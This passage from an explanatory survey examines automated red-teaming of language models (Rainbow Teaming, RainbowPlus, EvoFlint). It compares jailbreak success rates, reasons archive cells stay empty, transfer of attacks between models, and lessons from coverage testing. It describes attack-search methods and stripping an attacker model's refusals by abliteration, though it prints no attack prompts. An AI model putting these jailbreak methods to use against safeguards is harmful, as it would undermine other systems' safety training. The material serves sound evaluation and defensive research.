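| All prompts the mutator wrote | about 20,000 | at least 45% |

The first rate is high because it takes the best of about a hundred prompts per cell. The second includes weaker prompts, but only those that had already passed a harm check. The third also includes prompts that failed this check or were too similar to their parent, so it is the only one that measures how often an attempt succeeds. It is a minimum because the judge used for the reported results might have scored some of the discarded prompts as successes.

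Rainbow Teaming's 54% on the same dataset comes from 100 elites, so it should be compared with the 95.6%. Dang and colleagues created the one-prompt-per-cell variant for this comparison, and it scores higher than Rainbow Teaming on every target and dataset. However, the budgets may have been unequal. If their Rainbow Teaming wrote one prompt per iteration, as Ferret's baseline did, it chose its elites from 1,000 candidates instead of 20,000. Running times also differed. On Gemma-2-9B, where the lead was largest at 86 points, Rainbow Teaming ran for an average of 1.2 hours and RainbowPlus for 8.4.

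Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with nine other attack methods on HarmBench, this time using the 400 original requests as the denominator of the success rate. A request counts as one success if any attack built from it works, and RainbowPlus wrote ten candidates per iteration. If all ten reached the target and their outcomes were independent, a 15% success rate per attempt would be enough to break 80% of the requests. RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% over 12 targets, and the runner-up, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 77.2%.

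Nearly all of this lead comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Over the other 11 targets, RainbowPlus averaged 81.3% and AutoDAN-Turbo 80.9%. Dang and colleagues also took the competitors' figures for the ten open models from earlier papers instead of running those methods themselves. They computed both methods' results only for the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. RainbowPlus scored higher on GPT-4o mini (29.0% to 26.8%) but lower on GPT-4.1 nano (6.0% to 20.5%).

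## What do empty cells and full archives say about a model's safety?

In a comparison of attack methods, an empty cell counts against the method that failed to fill it. A developer testing a single model may take the same cell as a sign that the model is safe. Either conclusion can be wrong, because a cell can stay empty, or hold only failed attacks, for at least six reasons.

| Reason | How to test for it |
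|---|---|
| The target resists this kind of attack | Rule out the other five reasons |
| The search made too few attempts | Continue the search in that cell |
| The mutator can't write the attack, or refuses to | Read the prompts it wrote for the cell, then try another mutator or a human writer |
| The combination is impossible, or nearly so | Ask an expert to write one example |
| The category judge files these attacks elsewhere | Give the judge examples that people have already placed in the cell |
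| The harm judge misses the harmful responses | Have people read responses that the judge labelled safe |

Suppose each attempt in a cell works with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is then

P(no success) = (1 − p)^n

Rainbow Teaming makes at least 240 attempts per cell on average. If one attempt in 100 would work, the search has a 9% chance of missing the weakness. If only one in 1,000 would work, the chance is 79%. Cells where the model resists attacks get more attempts than average, because the search selects cells with weak attacks more often. Mitra's search made about 900 attempts for 216 cells, or about four per cell. Even if one attempt in ten would work in every cell, that search would find nothing in about two-thirds of them.

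A mutator with its own safety training may refuse to write about some topics, and the target then appears strong on those topics. Qiao and colleagues avoid this in EvoFlint by using a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B as the attacker, with its refusals suppressed by a procedure called abliteration. They explain that some conversations would otherwise end because the attacker refused, and those refusals would provide no information about the target.

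Some cells in Rainbow Teaming's trivia grid are nearly impossible to fill. One requires a question of 24 to 31 characters, the shortest length range, that starts with "when", concerns relationships, and gets a better answer from the large Llama 2 model than from the small one. But few of the empty cells in that experiment were impossible to fill. Two searches against the same target covered 97% and 90% of the grid, so at least 7% of the cells were empty in the weaker search only because of how it searched.

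A control target can rule out several reasons for an empty cell at once. For an open model, a developer can suppress the refusals in a copy and run the same search against it. If the cell stays empty, the target's safety training probably isn't the reason. If the search fills the cell, the mutator can write the attack, the combination exists and the judges can recognise it. The cell must then be empty for the original model because that model is resistant or the search budget was too small, and only a longer search can distinguish between the two.

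### An old test and a new search

Samvelyan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment provides a control of this kind, because they ran the same search before and after fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2-chat 7B to respond to 1,200 of their prompts with refusals written by Llama 2-chat 70B. The success rate of the 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the fine-tuned model still reached 39%.

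A developer who stopped after the first test would have thought the problem was solved. The 300 prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested whether the old attacks and close variants of them still worked. The new search could look for whatever the repair had missed, as a real attacker would.

The other 61% of the cells are more informative than unsuccessful cells usually are. The earlier archives had about 92 successes out of 100 and the new one had 39, so at least 53 cells must have changed from success to failure. The mutator had already written a working attack for each of those cells, so the combinations were possible. The repair is therefore the likely reason they now fail, at least for a search of 2,000 iterations. A longer search might find successful attacks for some of them again.

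The repaired model might simply refuse more requests in general. Samvelyan and colleagues found little change in its scores on standard tests of mathematics (22.4% to 21.9%) and knowledge (41.2% to 40.5%), and its helpfulness score from a reward model fell only from 0.518 to 0.513. These results rule out serious damage to the model, but they don't show how it treats harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, which an overcautious model wrongly refuses.

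The repair also seems to work against attacks from another method, because the success rate of PAIR on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to 0%. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and training would make the model even more robust, but they report only one round.

### Archives built against other models

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried the prompts from four models' finished archives on other models. They counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard judged any of four responses harmful.

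| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

Testing Llama 2 with the archive for Mistral would have shown a success rate of 1%, but a search against Llama 2 itself found attacks for nearly every cell. The prompts in a static archive are only as strong as they needed to be to work on the model they were written for. Once Mistral gives a very harmful response to a simple request, nothing pushes the search to make the request harder to refuse. This fits the pattern that Samvelyan and colleagues describe, in which prompts transfer better from safer models to less safe ones than the reverse.

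The choice of static archive can change which of two models looks safer. GPT-4o fails more often than Llama 3 on the prompts for Vicuna (41% against 16%) but less often on the prompts for Llama 2 (48% against 57%), although the second difference could be due to chance.

Nearly full archives can also hide a large difference in robustness. When each model was searched separately, GPT-4 judged the attacks successful 98% of the time for Mistral and 92% for Llama 2, which makes the models look about equally unsafe. Yet only 1% of the prompts in Mistral's archive worked on Llama 2, while 64% of the prompts in Llama 2's archive worked on Mistral. The search broke both models in almost every cell within 2,000 iterations, and the final archives don't record how much harder Llama 2 was to break. The number of attempts before the first success in each cell would show this.

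Old archives remain useful for checking that a repair still works, because the test takes little compute and can be repeated exactly. An old prompt that works on a new model shows that the model has that weakness, but a failed prompt doesn't rule out that other prompts could exploit the same weakness.

### EvoFlint's map

Qiao and colleagues want red-teaming to produce maps of where a model fails, rather than lists of successful attacks. EvoFlint's attack plans divide a conversation into phases, each with an objective and a turn limit. After each generation, a language model records what the conversations revealed about the target, and the most useful notes guide later plans.

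They drew the map by applying the plans for each of six risk categories to HarmBench requests in that category, 159 in total. The table compares the results with those of X-Teaming, the strongest of the six other methods they tested.

| Target | X-Teaming | EvoFlint | EvoFlint by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 98.7% | At least 96% in every category |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 94.3% | At least 47% in every category |
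| GPT-5.4 | 17.4% | 59.7% | Cybercrime 88%, misinformation 85%, chemical and biological 47%, illegal activity 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.2% | 35.8% | Cybercrime 91%, illegal activity 9%, chemical and biological 0% |

X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 requests for Claude when the evaluation ended, so that comparison is less certain than the others.

The last row is a good example of why maps are useful. A developer who knew only the total of 35.8% might spread the repair work over all six categories, although Claude's largest gap was in cybercrime. Coverage couldn't have shown this, because EvoFlint can keep plans that have never worked, whereas the map consists of success rates on a fixed set of requests.

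High rates on the map are easier to interpret than low ones. A rate of 91% means that working attacks exist, provided the harm judge is right. The 0% for chemical and biological harm could have any of the six causes in the first table, but results against other targets help narrow them down. The same method reached 47% in this category against GPT-5.4 and at least 96% against GPT-4o, so its attacker can write such attacks and its judge can recognise successful ones. The remaining explanations are that the target is resistant or that the budget was too small.

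Qiao and colleagues think that Claude's safety training is the most likely reason. They also write that budget, rather than a lack of further progress, determined how long their experiments ran, and they leave open whether more generations would find a gap. The search wrote 75 plans per category, 15 in each of five generations, and tried each plan three times. If 1% of the plans it could write would work, there would be a 47% chance that 75 independent plans all failed. If 4% would work, the chance would still be about 5%. The plans aren't independent, because later ones build on earlier ones, but the calculation shows that 75 plans are too few to rule out a rare success.

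EvoFlint records severity scores even for failed plans, and these could help researchers decide whether to search for longer. If severity in a cell rose with every generation, the search may have stopped too early. A longer search is less likely to help if the target model plainly refused every plan from the first generation to the last.

### What software testers learned about coverage

Software testers have long judged their tests by code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. If no test runs a piece of code, the tests will miss any bugs in it, so low coverage is a bad sign. It is harder to tell whether high coverage is a good sign.

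Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random sets of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the tests written by the programs' developers. They then used a tool to plant small errors in the programs, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition, and counted how many each set detected.

Test sets with higher coverage found more errors, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger sets run more code and also find more errors. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for the program Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, depending on the size of the sets and the type of coverage. They conclude that low coverage helps to find neglected code,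 but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are effective.

They also measured the share of errors that each set detected in the code it ran. For a database program called HSQLDB, sets with higher coverage tended to detect a smaller share (a correlation of −0.35). Archives can show the same pattern when a search fills more cells with weaker attacks, which raises coverage but lowers the attack success rate over the elites.

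Other researchers disagreed about the role of size. Gopinath and colleagues compared 250 Java projects and found that coverage predicted error detection well, and that knowing the number of tests didn't improve the prediction. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues reviewed the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed, because this creates unrealistic test sets. A programmer may write one test for each function, so the number of tests grows with coverage. In the paper's data on 231 real bugs, test sets with higher coverage were larger and more likely to detect the bug.

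The two positions are partly about different questions. A developer who keeps searching until more cells hold attacks will probably find more failures. But if two searches make the same number of attempts, the one with higher coverage has not necessarily found more failures. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

A full archive in which every attack failed can make a model look safer than it is, just as a program can pass all its tests and still have bugs. The *T-MAP* baseline that wrote one prompt per cell produced such an archive, but the full search broke the same agent in more than half of the cells. The baseline's archive showed only that the agent could refuse one attempt of each kind.

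### Coverage inside neural networks

Researchers have also tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate beyond a chosen threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how much this share depends on the threshold. In its example network of six neurons, the same activations give a coverage of 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

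Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two attack algorithms to also raise neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks that classified images or steered a car. Of 64 correlations between coverage and successful attacks, only two were strongly positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers claim only a lack of correlation and don't call neuron coverage useless. They warn against using it as a goal, because searching for higher coverage may worsen other qualities that make a test good.

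People can understand an archive cell such as fraud by role play and have reason to care about it, whereas nobody needs a particular neuron to become active. The warning about neuron coverage still applies, however, when a search gains archive coverage through attacks no real user would write.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies credited high coverage with finding faults that the search for adversarial inputs more likely found. Red-teaming methods also combine a search for strong attacks with an effort to cover a grid. To find out what the grid contributes, researchers have to remove it and keep the rest. OpenART's developers did this and found that most of their attacks worked without the archive.

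Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise a newer measure of neural coverage for departing from two basic principles, that adding a test should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests shouldn't matter. Archive coverage follows the first principle, since a filled cell stays filled. The elites in Rainbow Teaming may violate the second. If the comparison judge ranks attack A above B, B above C, and C above A, the attack that ends up in the cell depends on the order in which they were tried.

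### Estimating what the search hasn't found

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a search has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it for problems such as counting species. Suppose a biologist has caught n animals, and N₁ species appear exactly once among them. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is

P(next find is new) ≈ N₁ / n

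If a biologist catches 500 animals and 10 species appear only once, the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is 10/500, or 2%. This is because an animal picked at random from the 500 has a 10/500 chance of being the only one of its species, in which case it would have been a new discovery if the biologist had caught the other 499 first.

The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each input as an animal and its path through the program as the animal's species. If almost every observed path has turned up many times, the next input will probably not reveal a new one. A tester can then estimate the remaining risk even if no input has crashed the program.

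For a target language model, the finds would be successful attacks and the species would be kinds of weakness. An estimate of 2% would mean that the next successful attack has about a 2% chance of exposing a new kind. The number of undiscovered kinds would still be unknown, since one kind with a probability of 2% and a thousand very rare ones can give the same estimate.

An archive of elites doesn't keep the counts that the Good–Turing estimate needs. Suppose a search makes 500 successful attacks that fall into 60 cells, and ten of these cells receive only one attack. The estimate is 10/500, or 2%. But the archive keeps one attack per cell and discards the other 440, so applying the formula to the archive gives 60/60, or 100%. The result would be the same even if every cell had received hundreds of successful attacks. RainbowPlus keeps all the attacks that pass its check, and any other method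 could log its successful attacks.

Even complete counts would not be enough, because the formula assumes that each discovery is an independent draw from the same distribution. An evolutionary search breaks this assumption by design, since it makes new attacks from old ones and chooses cells according to earlier results. If it finds one trick and then writes 499 variations of it, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0%, however many other tricks would have worked. A filter that removes similar prompts can distort the counts in the opposite direction.

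A developer could avoid this by freezing the attacking model after the search and having it write a separate sample of prompts, without feeding any results back to it. The estimate would then be valid for this attacker with these settings, but not for a different model or a person with a new idea.

A fixed grid also has no place for a new kind of attack. Once each of Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells has received two successes, the estimated probability of a success in a new cell is zero. This is correct, since no other cells exist, but a new kind of attack would go into one of the old cells and look like a repetition.

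The classes would therefore have to remain open, like the species of Shelar and Desell or the tool sequences in *T-MAP*. The estimate would then depend on the rule for deciding whether two attacks are the same kind. Shelar and Desell's leader rule left 30% or 50% of the same prompts without a species, depending on the similarity measure. If each of these prompts counted as a kind seen once, the formula would give 30% or 50%, even before allowing for the adaptive search.

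### Coverage in safety claims

Grids can correct a common fault of human red-teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat. People with limited time often returned to the risk areas where harmful responses were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Rainbow Teaming instead sends most of its attempts to cells where the attacks are still weak.

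Feffer and colleagues recommend that red-teaming reports list the significant risk areas that the testers knowingly left out. An archive makes part of this easy because it lists the combinations the search was supposed to try. The developer still has to name whatever the grid leaves out, such as other languages or long conversations. Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for such reports, and only three of the six exercises they examined led to published examples of harmful behaviour.

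A safety claim based on an archive also needs to specify the target's exact configuration. Rainbow Teaming's success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B, as judged by GPT-4, was 92% without a system prompt, 82% with one that asked the model to be helpful, and 51% with an older one that stressed safety. At least 41 of the 100 cells therefore changed from success to failure when the older prompt was added, although the model's weights were the same. Samvelyan and colleagues note that this prompt also made the model refuse some harmless questions, which is why its developers had withdrawn it. A developer who tested with that prompt and released the model without it would be reporting unsuccessful cells for a configuration that was not released.
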